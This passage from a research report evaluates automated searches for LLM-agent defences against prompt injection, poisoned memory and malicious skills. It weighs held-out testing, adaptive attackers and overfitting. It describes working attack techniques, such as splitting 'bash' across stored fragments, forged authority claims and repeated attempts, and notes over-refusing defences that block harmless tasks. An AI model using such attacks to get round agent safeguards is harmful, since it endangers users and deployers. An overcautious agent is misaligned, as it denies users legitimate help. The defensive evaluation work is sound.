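| Harmony Harness, SecRepoBench | 11 | 6 | 55% | 42% to 70% |
| Harmony Harness, BaxBench | 6 | 3 | 50% | 29% to 80% |
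| Meta-Harness, security only, SecRepoBench | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0% to 67% |
| DGM, BaxBench | 3 | 1 | 34% | 0% to 100% |

Every method's ratio also depends on the same starting harness. If that harness had happened to pass one more search task, every gain on the search set would have been one task smaller, and all the ratios would have changed together.

The ratio also ignores the size of the benefit, and larger samples wouldn't fix that. A search that gains one task on each set keeps 100% of its gain, while Harmony Harness kept 55% but gained six unfamiliar tasks, which most companies would prefer. Reporting the two gains in points, with the number of tasks behind them, lets the reader work out the ratio and see how much the harness improved.

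### A lower score or a wrong choice

The search may still have picked the right defence even if held-out scores are lower than search scores. Suppose three of the telephone company's candidates score 80, 70 and 60 in the search and 65, 58 and 50 on sealed tasks. Every score has dropped, but the first candidate is still the best, so the company has only overestimated how well it works. If the sealed scores were 58, 65 and 50, the average drop would be the same, but the search would have picked the wrong candidate.

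The gap doesn't distinguish these cases. Checking whether the order has changed requires running several candidates on the sealed tasks after the search has picked its winner. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) reports such a check on the ten best harnesses from a *Meta-Harness* search. On mathematics problems with a Gemini model, the harness chosen on development tasks scored 46.0% on the test, and the best of the ten scored 49.0%. With a Sonnet model, the figures were 29.0% and 32.5%. Choosing the wrong harness therefore lost at most about 3 points, and probably less, because the best of ten test scores is partly luck. *AIRA_2* reports a similar loss of about 4 percentile ranks after 24 hours of search.

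Both results suggest that search scores can be too high and still be a fairly good way to choose among candidates from one search. The reversed order of the two telecom winners suggests that comparisons between searches may be less reliable. The worst reversal is when the winner has a higher search score than the starting harness but a lower held-out score, because the company would have done better not to search. This happened in the *Harmony Harness* search that rewrote its harness as a single block.

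*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents that write algorithms for recordings of Quran recitation, tests the two problems separately. Before any runs, the researchers fixed three hypotheses. The first was about the size of each agent's gap, the second about whether one agent's lead over the other would narrow or reverse on held-out data, and the third about whether both agents would still beat an empty starting program by a wide margin.

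A small gap doesn't mean that a defence is good. An agent that refuses everything scores 0 on both sets and has no gap. In a less extreme case on BaxBench, the function-only version of *Meta-Harness* gained one task in security on each of the search set and the familiar held-out set. Its gain carried over in full, but nearly half the exploits still worked. The unreviewed telecom defence had a gap of −18.8, but with a held-out score of 76.2 it is still far better than a defence that scores 50 on both sets. A company should choose a defence by its held-out score and use the gap to judge whether the search can be trusted.

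### A protocol for a defence search

Before the search starts, the company should write down the judge, the score, the rule for choosing a winner, the tie-break and the number of searches. It should also seal the held-out tasks and anything that could reveal results on them, including logs, individual verdicts and totals. It should put tasks that share a template or an attack type in the same set, so that near-copies don't appear in both the search set and the held-out set. Someone not involved in the search should run the final test.

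A validation set doesn't count as sealed. In *VERSE* (2026), another harness search, the optimiser sees the validation accuracy after every round, along with which validation tasks its last edit fixed or broke. Validation results are still useful for choosing a version. The harness chosen this way matched or beat the final one on separate test tasks in 15 of 18 runs.

The size of the sealed set depends on the difference the company needs to detect. The 95% margins below assume 80% utility, 15% ASR and equal numbers of harmless tasks and attacks. The paired column also assumes that the two defences have different outcomes on 15% of tasks.

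| Sealed tasks | One score | Difference between two defences, unpaired | Difference between two defences, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 11 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 7 points | 5 points |

For most purposes, a reasonable target is 400 sealed test cases, split equally between harmless tasks and attacks. The equal split matters because, with Li and colleagues' 30 harmless tasks and 70 attacks, the harmless tasks account for about three quarters of the variance. One search and a good sealed test are enough to judge a single finished defence. Showing that one search method beats another takes at least five searches per method, and more if the expected advantage is under 20 points.

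The company should also test the unchanged defence twice and compare the runs as if they were different defences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, in which the true difference is known to be zero. If the comparison often shows a difference, the error bars are too narrow. Miller warns against setting the model's randomness to zero to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under test.

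The published results should give utility, direct ASR and indirect ASR as counts, separately for the search, validation and sealed sets, with the undefended agent's results beside them. They should cover every search, including failed ones, and state how many candidates each search tried. A combined total can hide a gap. *HarnessCompass* gives a combined total alongside its separate results. A tenth of the tasks guided the search, so inflating the search score by 10 points would raise that total by only 1.

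Reports should also list any dropped tasks. Li and colleagues and *Harmony Harness* both drop tasks that fail for technical reasons. One published utility of 79.3% matches 23 of 29 tasks but no whole number out of 30, which suggests that one task was dropped. A paired comparison has to drop the same tasks for both defences, and readers can check this only if the results for each task are public.

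A sealed set needs replacing as soon as its results have influenced a design, a choice between defences or a decision to search again. It also needs replacing if its tasks become public or if nearly every candidate passes them. Because a sealed set will eventually need replacing, the company could prepare 1,200 tasks, seal them in three blocks of 400 and open one block for each round of development. Once a block is open, the company can add its tasks to the search set, which makes the next search depend less on luck.

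## What other defence searches and a competition report

Three other systems build an agent's defence automatically, but their published figures come from different kinds of test. Ruan and colleagues score their system, HARD, on tasks that the search never used. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a guard called SkillSonar. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, which keeps adding to its defence during the benchmark run. Of the two papers with separate test tasks, only the HARD paper gives search and held-out results side by side, and only for one kind of attack.

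| System | What the search edits | How it settles on a final version | Tasks behind the main figures | Comparison the results allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARD | A written policy and rules that block actions | Runs a fixed number of rounds | A separate half of each task set | Search and held-out ASR for one attack |
| SkillSonar | Written guidance that the agent loads | Takes the best score on training tasks | Separate attacks, some of unfamiliar kinds | Search ASR and held-out ASR, from different parts of the paper |
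| EVOLVE | A library of small checking programs | Keeps every program that passes an audit | The records from which the library grows | Growing library and frozen library on the same records |

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) adds evidence from Security Arena, a competition in which teams built defences and the organisers tested them on hidden scenarios.

### HARD's held-out results

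HARD works on both parts of a harness, the text the model reads and the code that handles its actions. After each round, a language model called the router sorts the attacks that succeeded. If the harm came from a recognisable command, the router passes the failure to a model that writes blocking rules. If the agent trusted something it shouldn't have, the router passes the failure to a model that rewrites the policy.

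Two of the paper's cases show why its defence needs both a policy and blocking rules. In one, the user asked for a list of programs that run with administrator rights and called it a security audit. The policy made an exception for authorised audits, and the agent accepted the user's description without proof, but a blocking rule stopped the search command. In the other, the user asked for a software package that would secretly steal cloud passwords. The policy led the agent to refuse. The blocking rule missed the harmful code because it looked for two suspicious terms on the same line, and the code had them on different lines. Ruan and colleagues tested each repair on the attack that had prompted it, so these cases don't show whether the repairs work on new attacks.

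The main results do test this. For each of four threats, the team divided the tasks in half, with between 51 and 82 for the search and between 52 and 83 for the final test. Besides direct and indirect attacks, they covered poisoned memory, where someone has planted false notes in the agent's long-term memory, and poisoned skills, where an installed package of instructions and code is malicious. These are the held-out attack success rates in per cent:

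| Threat | No defence | Best hand-written defence | HARD, main text | HARD, results table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 66.3 | 36.1 | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Indirect attack | 20.5 | 19.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9 | 36.5 | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| Poisoned skill | 60.5 | 39.5 | 10.2 | 7.4 |

The paper gives two sets of figures for the same version of HARD without explaining the difference. The figures in the text fit four pooled runs, for example 51 successes in 332 direct attacks. Three of the figures in the results table fit a single run, for example 6 successes in 81 attacks through poisoned skills. The table's poisoned-memory figure doesn't fit a single run of 52 tasks, so pooling can't fully explain the difference. Both sets show a large improvement over no defence, but the size of the improvement on poisoned memory is uncertain.

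HARD also ran a separate search for each threat, so the four rates come from four different defences, each tested on the kind of attack it was built against. A company would need one defence against all four, and the combined rules could lower utility or conflict with each other.

The procedure doesn't compare finished versions and keep the best, so its final score can't be inflated by picking a version that scored well by luck. It can still overfit its rules to the search tasks. It also learns only from successful attacks and doesn't use harmless tasks to choose which failures to repair, which can cause serious problems.

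When the team used GPT-5.5 to write the defence against poisoned memory, the ASR fell from 63.9% to 20.3% and the agent completed 94.9% of harmless tasks. Benign utility minus ASR rose from 24.2 to 74.6 (calculated). But utility under attack fell from 57.8% to 7.2%, so the agent was nearly useless whenever an attack was present. When GLM-5.2 wrote the defence, utility under attack rose to 85.9%. A search for this kind of defence has to measure utility under attack as well, because a test on clean tasks can miss the damage completely.

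### Rules that fitted the search tasks

The side-by-side results concern an attack spread over several messages, each of which looks harmless by itself. In one example, the attacker had the agent store "ba" under one label and "sh" under another, supposedly to debug a problem, and later asked it to join them and run the result. The final request did not contain the word "bash", the name of a program that executes commands, so none of the 18 blocking rules in HARD's combined version matched it. The version with only a written policy refused, because the policy covered disguised commands and intentions that build up over several messages.

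The published percentages correspond to these numbers of successful attacks:

| Version of HARD | 82 search tasks: before | 82 search tasks: after | 83 held-out tasks: before | 83 held-out tasks: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking rules only | 30 | 19 | 24 | 22 |
| Policy only | 30 | 9 | 24 | 4 |
| Both | 30 | 6 | 24 | 10 |

The version with only blocking rules grew to 97 rules, which stopped 11 more attacks on the search tasks but only 2 more on the held-out tasks. The policy reduced successful attacks by about 20 on each set. These results are a clearer example of overfitting than a gap between two scores alone, because the starting results are available for both sets.

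The combined version did best on the search tasks, but the policy alone did best on the held-out ones, so an engineer who chose between them by search results would have picked the wrong defence. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the blocking rules dealt with the easy failures, which left the policy with fewer examples to learn from. That is plausible, but chance could also explain the difference on the held-out tasks, which is only six attacks, about 1.7 standard errors (calculated), and comes from one search per version.

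To prevent this problem, HARD's instructions forbid the writing models from memorising task names, exact wording and file names, and tell the policy writer to broaden any principle that fits only one scenario. The rule writer still produced patterns that an attacker could avoid by rephrasing. Telling a model not to overfit doesn't seem to be enough, at least when its output has to be a literal pattern. Li and colleagues used independent review to address the same weakness.

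### A guard that the agent loads as a skill

SkillSonar protects against malicious skills. Such a skill might help the agent write a report but also include instructions to copy private files somewhere the attacker can reach. The guard is also a skill, made of written guidance. Before taking a risky action, the agent is supposed to compare the action with the user's task and then go ahead, find a safer way or ask the user to confirm.

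Yang, Miao and colleagues used 95 malicious cases and 11 harmless tasks to search for better versions. The search arranges versions in a tree, with each version leading to three revisions. It tests new versions cheaply on one group of tasks, then runs a full test of the promising ones on another. It uses the full-test results as feedback for the next revisions and selects the version with the best full-test score. The score depends mostly on ASR, with small adjustments for utility, interruptions and cost. Each search tries at most about 31 versions.

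In the full tests, the ASR fell from 30.0% for the starting guard to 7.8%. With the finished guard, the held-out ASR was 10.4% on 52 attacks of familiar kinds and 11.5% on 59 attacks of two kinds that the search had never used. Without a guard, those rates were 48.2% and 60.6%. The held-out rates with the finished guard are 2.6 and 3.7 points higher than the search result. With so few attacks, these differences could easily be due to chance. The standard error of the 10.4% rate is about 4 points (calculated). The search tasks also have no unguarded result, so readers can't correct for differences in difficulty.

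The paper compares the finished guard with no guard on the held-out attacks, but it doesn't report how the starting guard did there, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the search. Some of it came from the researchers' own choices, such as telling the agent to call SkillSonar before doing anything else. Without that instruction, 40.0% of familiar and 58.2% of unfamiliar attacks succeeded. When the researchers put the same guidance into one long, standing instruction, the rates were 35.3% and 43.7%, so the way the agent received the guidance clearly mattered, even when its content stayed the same.

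A second search provides some evidence that the result wasn't luck. The first search used GLM-5 as the agent's model, and the second used Kimi-K2.6. Yang, Miao and colleagues then tested both finished guards with different models on the same 52 familiar attacks. With GLM-5, the two guards let through 10.4% and 11.2% of attacks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 the rates were 9.6% and 5.9%, and with GPT-5.4 both were 1.9%. These results were much closer than those of the two reviewed file-system searches in the EvoSafeHarness study, which ended 30 points apart. Two searches are too few to measure the usual spread, but the comparison suggests that it may depend heavily on the system and the tasks.

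### Does stopping several attacks mean stopping new ones?

SkillSonar's 11.5% on unfamiliar attacks supports what people who build defences often hope, that a defence that resists several kinds of attack will also resist kinds they haven't tried. The search used attacks involving false descriptions, unsafe commands, lasting side effects and wasted resources, while the unfamiliar attacks involved actions beyond the agent's permission and the misuse of private data. A general instruction to stay within the user's task could reasonably cover them all.

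But the unfamiliar attacks were new only in the kind of harm. All the attacks use the same 15 user tasks and come from the same procedure. SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark from another project, is a harder test. SkillSonar reduced the ASR there from 93.3% to 52.9%, the best result of any method the team tried, while an ordinary safety instruction only reduced it to 83.3%. However, SkillSonar removed only about 43% of the successful attacks on that benchmark, compared with about 80% on the team's own held-out sets (calculated).

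The result on unfamiliar attacks also varied by model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, SkillSonar let through 25.4% of them, compared with 9.6% of familiar ones. With GLM-5, a standard permission setting in the coding agent Claude Code did slightly better than SkillSonar on unfamiliar attacks. This setting asks for confirmation before edits and tool calls. Its ASR was 7.3%, and utility under attack was 71.5% with both defences. On familiar attacks, SkillSonar's ASR was a little lower and its utility was about 13 points higher.

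An experiment by Jain and colleagues shows that a fix can have a narrow effect. They added one hand-written paragraph to the defending model's instructions, telling it to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Across three models and six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270.

Nearly 60% of that reduction came from two scenarios with false claims of authority. In one, a paper's author added forged reviewer scores to a reply, and in the other, a player pretended to be a game administrator to get items for free. Successful attacks in these two scenarios fell from 23 of 90 attempts to none. In another scenario, a coding assistant had to keep a previous user's password secret, and attackers succeeded in 18 of 45 attempts both with and without the paragraph. A claim of authority and a request for help with code exploit different mistakes, so there was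 little reason to expect one paragraph to stop both.

If a defence resists several attacks because of one general principle, it will probably resist new attacks that the principle covers. The number of attacks it has already stopped is much weaker evidence, because fifty attacks that all falsely claim authority test only one weakness. Leaving out whole kinds of attack, as Yang, Miao and colleagues did, is a much better test than leaving out individual examples.

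### What a collection of attacks can miss

Luck can affect the choice of attacks as well as the choice of defences. Yang, Miao and colleagues kept a malicious case only if the attack had succeeded once in a trial. When they reran the held-out cases without a guard, only about half succeeded. An attack that works half the time will often succeed in its trial and fail later. The judge was also sometimes too lenient, and a manual check found that 12% of its reported successes were wrong. The models used may also have differed. Since a set of "confirmed" attacks can be considerably weaker than it appears, a defence needs to be compared with an undefended run made at the same time.

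Stored attacks also work less well against models they weren't written for. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times against each of three models. The replays worked 67.2% of the time against the original model but only 11.8% of the time against the other two. A company that reuses attacks collected against another model could therefore see a low ASR before it has added any defence. This would leave the optimiser few failures to learn from and could make a weak defence look strong.

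Using several attacking models is one way to get more variety. In the same study, three attackers together found 53 distinct successful inputs against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 24 for the best attacker alone, but the three had three times as many attempts in total. The researchers also counted two inputs as distinct unless their text was identical, and the 53 is the sum of the three attackers' separate counts. Two language models will rarely write identical messages, even if they use the same trick, so the count doesn't show how many different techniques the attackers found.

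GPT-5.4 won only 7 of 105 battles against Gemini, but five of those wins came from the game scenario, where Claude Opus 4.6, with 22 wins overall, had none in five attempts. A search set built only from Opus's successful attacks would have omitted this weakness. In the later experiment, however, Opus won 10 of 15 battles in the same scenario before the paragraph was added. Its earlier lack of wins may have come from having only five attempts, so more attempts with Opus alone might also have found the weakness.

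For a defence search, it would help to label each attack by the mistake it exploits and report how many of each kind the search set contains. Otherwise the optimiser may spend most of its rounds on defences against whichever attack technique is easiest to generate, since each repeated attack counts separately towards the score.

### EVOLVE's library grows during the benchmark

EVOLVE judges whether an agent's recorded interaction is safe. When it finds a risk that calls for a check, it writes a small program to do the check, looks for a similar program in its library and may merge the two. The same language model then audits the program under separate instructions. The program can go through up to three rounds of repairs before it is added to the library, where EVOLVE can reuse it on later records.

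Yang, Liu and colleagues report the results of this process on three benchmarks, including all 571 records of R-Judge. The process doesn't choose a winning version and, as described, never uses the correct answers, so its scores are not search scores in the usual sense. Each record is new when EVOLVE first reads it, but EVOLVE can write a check for that record before judging it. The scores therefore measure how well the whole process works while it can still write code, not how well the finished library would work on new records.

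A further test comes closer to that question. The team froze the library after a run on 252 R-Judge records about everyday applications and used it to judge the same 252 records again. These are the results with GPT-4o, converted to whole records from the published rates:

| Condition | Correct judgements out of 252 | Harmless records wrongly called unsafe, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the library | 158 | 91 |
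| GPT-4o with the frozen library | 197 | 53 |

The library clearly helped on these records. But without it, GPT-4o called nearly everything unsafe, and a program that always answered "unsafe" would have got 155 right. Even with the library, the model wrongly flagged more than half the harmless records. An agent that stopped at every flag would be very frustrating to use, though harmless benchmark records may look more suspicious than everyday requests.

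During the original run, EVOLVE had judged about 238 of the 252 records correctly. The frozen library got 41 fewer right. Unfamiliar tasks can't explain this loss, because the library had been built from the same records. The frozen test allowed only one stored program per record and no new ones, so much of EVOLVE's success may depend on writing or adapting a check for each case. That could still be useful in practice, but the growing library's score is weak evidence of how well a frozen copy would perform.

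EVOLVE reached similar final accuracy when the researchers changed the order of the records, which is some evidence that its result doesn't depend on a lucky order. The test that the paper describes as using unseen attacks is weaker evidence. The researchers took 50 risky records from R-Judge and disguised them in four ways, for instance by translating them or wrapping them in a story. EVOLVE judged 92% to 100% of them correctly in the three conditions for which the paper gives figures. Since the sample contained no harmless records, a program that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

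The audit looks for ten types of ordinary software weakness. With two of the models, the researchers found at least one in over 20% of newly written programs on average. The audit is worthwhile because a defence with a security hole can itself be attacked. But it doesn't check for overfitting either, so a program with none of these weaknesses can still recognise only the one record that led to it.

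### The Security Arena competition

In March and April 2026, teams submitted 20 defending and 21 attacking harnesses to Security Arena. All used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, so differences between defenders came from the instructions and code around it. During development, the entries fought 93,291 battles on ten public scenarios. The organisers then ran 18,422 battles on 21 hidden scenarios, where an attacker had up to ten rounds to make the defender do something forbidden.

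Attackers won 29.6% of the hidden battles against the organisers' simple baseline, excluding battles in which the defender crashed. Nineteen of the 20 teams did better, although two were ahead by only about 0.1 percentage points. The median team's rate was about 16%, and the best was 5.7%. So a defence chosen and revised on visible tests can also work on hidden ones. Most teams had either learned something from the public scenarios that also worked on the hidden ones, or already known something that did.

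The results can't show how much protection the teams lost between the public and hidden scenarios. That would require public and hidden attack results for the same version of each harness. The records link each team's entries, but they don't establish that the same version was used in the harmless public tasks and the hidden battles. A team whose ranking changed may have changed its code in between.

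Scenario difficulty also makes raw changes in ASR hard to interpret. When the organisers ran the baseline attacker against the baseline defender, the attacker won all 50 battles in one hidden scenario and none in three others. With differences that large, an average over ten such scenarios has a standard error of about 12 points (calculated). Comparing teams on the same scenarios removes much of this problem, because the hard scenarios were mostly hard for everyone. The choice of weaknesses to test still matters, because a team that handles forged authority well gains from every scenario that includes it.

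The rule for counting crashes affected the ranking even more. The harness of T10, the best team in the table above the baseline, finished only about half of its battles, and T10 lost just 25 of the 438 it finished. The competition had counted unfinished battles as wins for the attacker. Under that rule, T10's ASR would be about 53%, which would put it last instead of first (calculated). Another team, T21, would fall from seventh to second last. Neither change is related to overfitting. A company might reasonably prefer either rule, since a crashed agent leaks no information but is also of no use, but it has to choose the rule before it looks at the results.

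The results showed little sign that teams had become secure by refusing ordinary requests. The median team answered 96.6% of harmless questions helpfully on the first attempt, and teams with lower ASRs did about as well as the others. T12, for example, had an ASR of 8.5% and answered 97.8% helpfully. But the harmless questions came from the ten public scenarios, while the attack results came from the hidden ones. The comparison would therefore miss a harness that had learned to recognise the public scenarios and answered freely there but refused too much elsewhere.

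The competition is good evidence about defences that teams had revised using visible tests, but much weaker evidence about automated search. Jain and colleagues did not control how the teams worked, and people bring knowledge and judgement that an optimiser may not use. A person may reject a rule that looks absurd even if it raises the score. An automatic optimiser can try many more versions and read every log, which gives it more chances to find both useful rules and accidental patterns. Organisers could test the difference by accepting entries from automated searches under the same rules, with the same public scenarios and a fixed number of submissions, and then running every final version on the hidden scenarios.

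## Adaptive attackers and agents in use

The attacks in a sealed set are new to the optimiser, but nobody rewrites them when they fail. A real attacker whose planted ticket comment didn't work would change it and post it again. The sealed ASR can therefore be accurate for the attacks in the set and still be much lower than that attacker's success rate.

The attacker in effect runs a search against the finished defence. When a company picks the best of 20 candidate defences, part of the winner's score is luck, but an attacker who tries 20 versions of an attack may need only one lucky success.

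CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, provides an early measurement of the difference. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, then tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

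The percentages are out of date, but the design is still good. The attackers were also tested on held-out tasks, so the 81% can't come from attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later reported that attackers who tuned their methods to each target got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

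*AutoDojo* compares ten hand-designed defences under both kinds of attack, with five models. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard one. The adaptive attacker, with its six rounds per target, learns only how often it succeeded. These are four of the results with GPT-4o-mini, as ASRs in per cent:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 |
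| ProtectAI | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 |

An engineer who chose among these four by the fixed attack would have picked PIGuard, which came third against the adaptive attacker. The order also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard's ASR rose only to 4.6%, while DRIFT's rose from 3.9% to 9.0%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against the undefended agent, so hardly any difference between defences could be measured with it.

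PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter all screen the text that the agent reads. Defences that restrict the agent's actions generally resisted attacks better. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE each kept the ASR at or below 11% in every category of user task. ROPE is a newer defence that checks where each value in an action came from. Members of the *AutoDojo* team also designed ROPE, so its good result needs independent confirmation. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

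The adaptive attacker keeps whichever text succeeded on the most user requests. If the published adaptive rates were measured on those same requests, they are search scores for the attack, and luck will have inflated them a little. CAISI avoided this by testing its attacks on held-out tasks.

The problem is larger in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares each defence's worst result under fixed attacks with its worst under six adaptive ones. With one small model, these averaged 21.7% and 41.8% respectively. But the fixed figure comes from 420 cases, and the adaptive figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. Picking the worst of six results on 40 cases could also raise the adaptive figure by up to about 10 points by chance (calculated). Adaptation probably explains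 some of the 20-point difference, but the study can't show how much.

He and colleagues explain that most of the defences they tested are weak because those defences rely on checking whether a piece of text looks like an attack, and the attacker controls its wording. They recommend checking instead whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker doesn't control.

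### An independent test of Progent

In Progent, a language model writes a list of permitted tool calls, and ordinary code enforces it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on three of AgentDojo's four environments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and averaged the results over three runs of the whole experiment.

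| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, but this is better evidence about the attack than about Progent. Narisetty and colleagues wrote the attack by hand to mislead the model that sets the permissions, and they suspect that the new wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't revise it after seeing the results, so it was designed with the defence in mind but not improved through trial and error. An attacker who used whichever of the two attacks worked better in each environment would have averaged 4.8% (calculated).

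The zeros for office work also lower all three means. The small model did not follow the planted instructions there even without a defence. Over banking and Slack alone, the standard attack's success rate fell from about 39% to 6% (calculated), which is still a sixfold reduction.

This protection reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The team describes its results as preliminary. They haven't been peer reviewed, and the team's company builds security tools based on the same approach, but they are consistent with *AutoDojo*, where a more capable attacker succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. Neither study shows what would happen if an attacker could do harm using only permitted actions.

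### Adaptive tests of searched defences

A defence found by automated search might be especially vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, because the optimiser shaped it around one collection of attacks. But a search can also find checks on the agent's actions that still work when an attack is reworded. All 15 defences in Li and colleagues' main results checked the agent's proposed actions, and only two still scanned incoming text for planted instructions. Both of those protected Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that resisted attacks best. The scanner is a second copy of the agent's own model, so with a weaker model it would miss the tricks that fool the agent.

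Li and colleagues tested one searched defence against an adaptive attacker. They froze the defence they had found for GLM-5.2 on Agent-SafetyBench, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, revised each attack after seeing what the agent had done and how the judge had ruled. The share of tasks on which any attempt had succeeded rose as follows:

| Adaptive attempts allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
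| ASR so far | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 17.9% |

The team concludes that the defence stays robust. The rise is small, but the test was probably small too. The number of tasks isn't published. The smallest number that fits all the percentages is 28, with three, then four, then five successes. With 28 tasks, the 95% interval around the final 17.9% would run from about 8% to 36% (calculated). Multiples of 28 would also fit, and with 56 tasks the interval would be 10% to 30%. The full sealed set of 240 tasks doesn't fit the percentages.

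With 28 tasks, the attacker would have started with 25 that the original attacks hadn't broken, and would have broken two of them. There are no results for the same attacker against the undefended agent, so it's unclear whether the defence worked or the attacker was weak. The choice of attacker can matter a lot. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack agents, found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The test of the defence also covered only one of the five routes by which Agent-SafetyBench delivers attacks.

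The results for HARD are less reassuring. Ruan and colleagues used an attacker that kept its harmful goal and revised its direct request after each response. These attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against the combined version of HARD, 30.1% against the best hand-written defence, and 36.1% against the undefended agent. The rates fit 22, 25 and 30 successes in 83 attacks (calculated). On those counts, the combined version stopped three more attacks than the hand-written defence, and its improvement over no defence is only about 1.3 standard errors.

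HARD removed roughly four fifths of the successes of fixed direct attacks and about a quarter (calculated) of the adaptive attacker's. The success rates of the two kinds of attack shouldn't be compared directly, because 66.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and only 36.1% of the adaptive ones did, whereas a stronger attacker would be expected to succeed more often. The description also doesn't make clear whether the attacker revised its requests separately against each defence. If it revised them against only one agent, the results for the others show how well attacks transfer, and an attacker that revised its requests against HARD might have done better.

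An adaptive test has to come after the search has finished. Wang and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only after every defence in the comparison was final, and didn't use the results to adjust any of them. A team that repairs its defence after an adaptive test needs a different attacker for the next test.

### More than one attempt

Even an attacker who never revises the text gains from repeating it, because an agent may respond differently each time. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%. The attacker targeting the telephone company could post 20 ticket comments in an afternoon.

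Real attempts aren't independent, so the risk usually grows more slowly than this. When CAISI repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen almost to 100%. Some goals are evidently much harder to achieve than others, and repeating an attack helps least with the hardest goals.

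Newer models show the same pattern at lower rates. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports results for several models on one benchmark. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with the 38% expected if attempts were independent (calculated). For Claude Opus 5, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. A company comparing published rates has to check how many attempts each rate allows. It should also decide how many attempts it would allow a real attacker before closing the account.

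### What an average hides

An overall ASR gives the same weight to an attack that sends a harmless email as to one that steals a customer's files. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending an innocuous email to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A company could learn little about its likely losses from the average ASR of 57%, because some goals were achieved far more often than others and the damage varied even more.

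Li and colleagues published an unusually detailed audit of the attacks that their defences failed to stop. Over five models and three domains, 105 of 1,050 sealed attacks still succeeded, down from 479 without a defence. The reduction was very uneven:

| Kind of attack | Attacks | Succeeded, no defence | Succeeded, searched defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: phone number leaked through planted text | 15 | 10 | 0 |
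| Finance: data stolen through planted text | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| File system: unauthorised access requested by the user | 45 | 36 | 15 |
| Finance: scam aimed at a client | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Finance: soliciting options trades | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Telecom: financial fraud | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| All 53 kinds | 1,050 | 479 | 105 |

The search made no measurable difference to client scams, options solicitation or telecom fraud. In these attacks the action itself is allowed, such as emailing a client whom the user named, and the harm is in the content of the message. A check that compares actions with requests will let these attacks through. The same kind of check makes some searched defences hard to defeat by rewording, so a company's defence could do well against adaptive attackers and still fail to stop a fraudulent message.

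The remaining failures also differ by source. In the file system, 43 of 57 came from the user's own requests, where comparing the action with the request can't help. In finance, 24 of 41 came from planted text, which often changed the content or amounts in a legitimate task. The two groups need different fixes, which can't be seen from the overall 10%.

The audit is too small to show much about any single kind of attack. The 15 client scams are three tasks, each run with five models, and some kinds have only one task (calculated). The defences' apparent successes are also uncertain at this size. For 28 of the 53 kinds, no attack succeeded against the searched defences, but for seven of those 28, none had succeeded against the undefended agents either.

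Rare and severe harms are the hardest to test for. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes (calculated). Each of these sealed sets has only 70 attacks. For an action such as transferring a customer's phone number to a stranger, requiring a person's approval is more practical than trying to prove by sampling that the agent will never do it.

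### What changes after deployment

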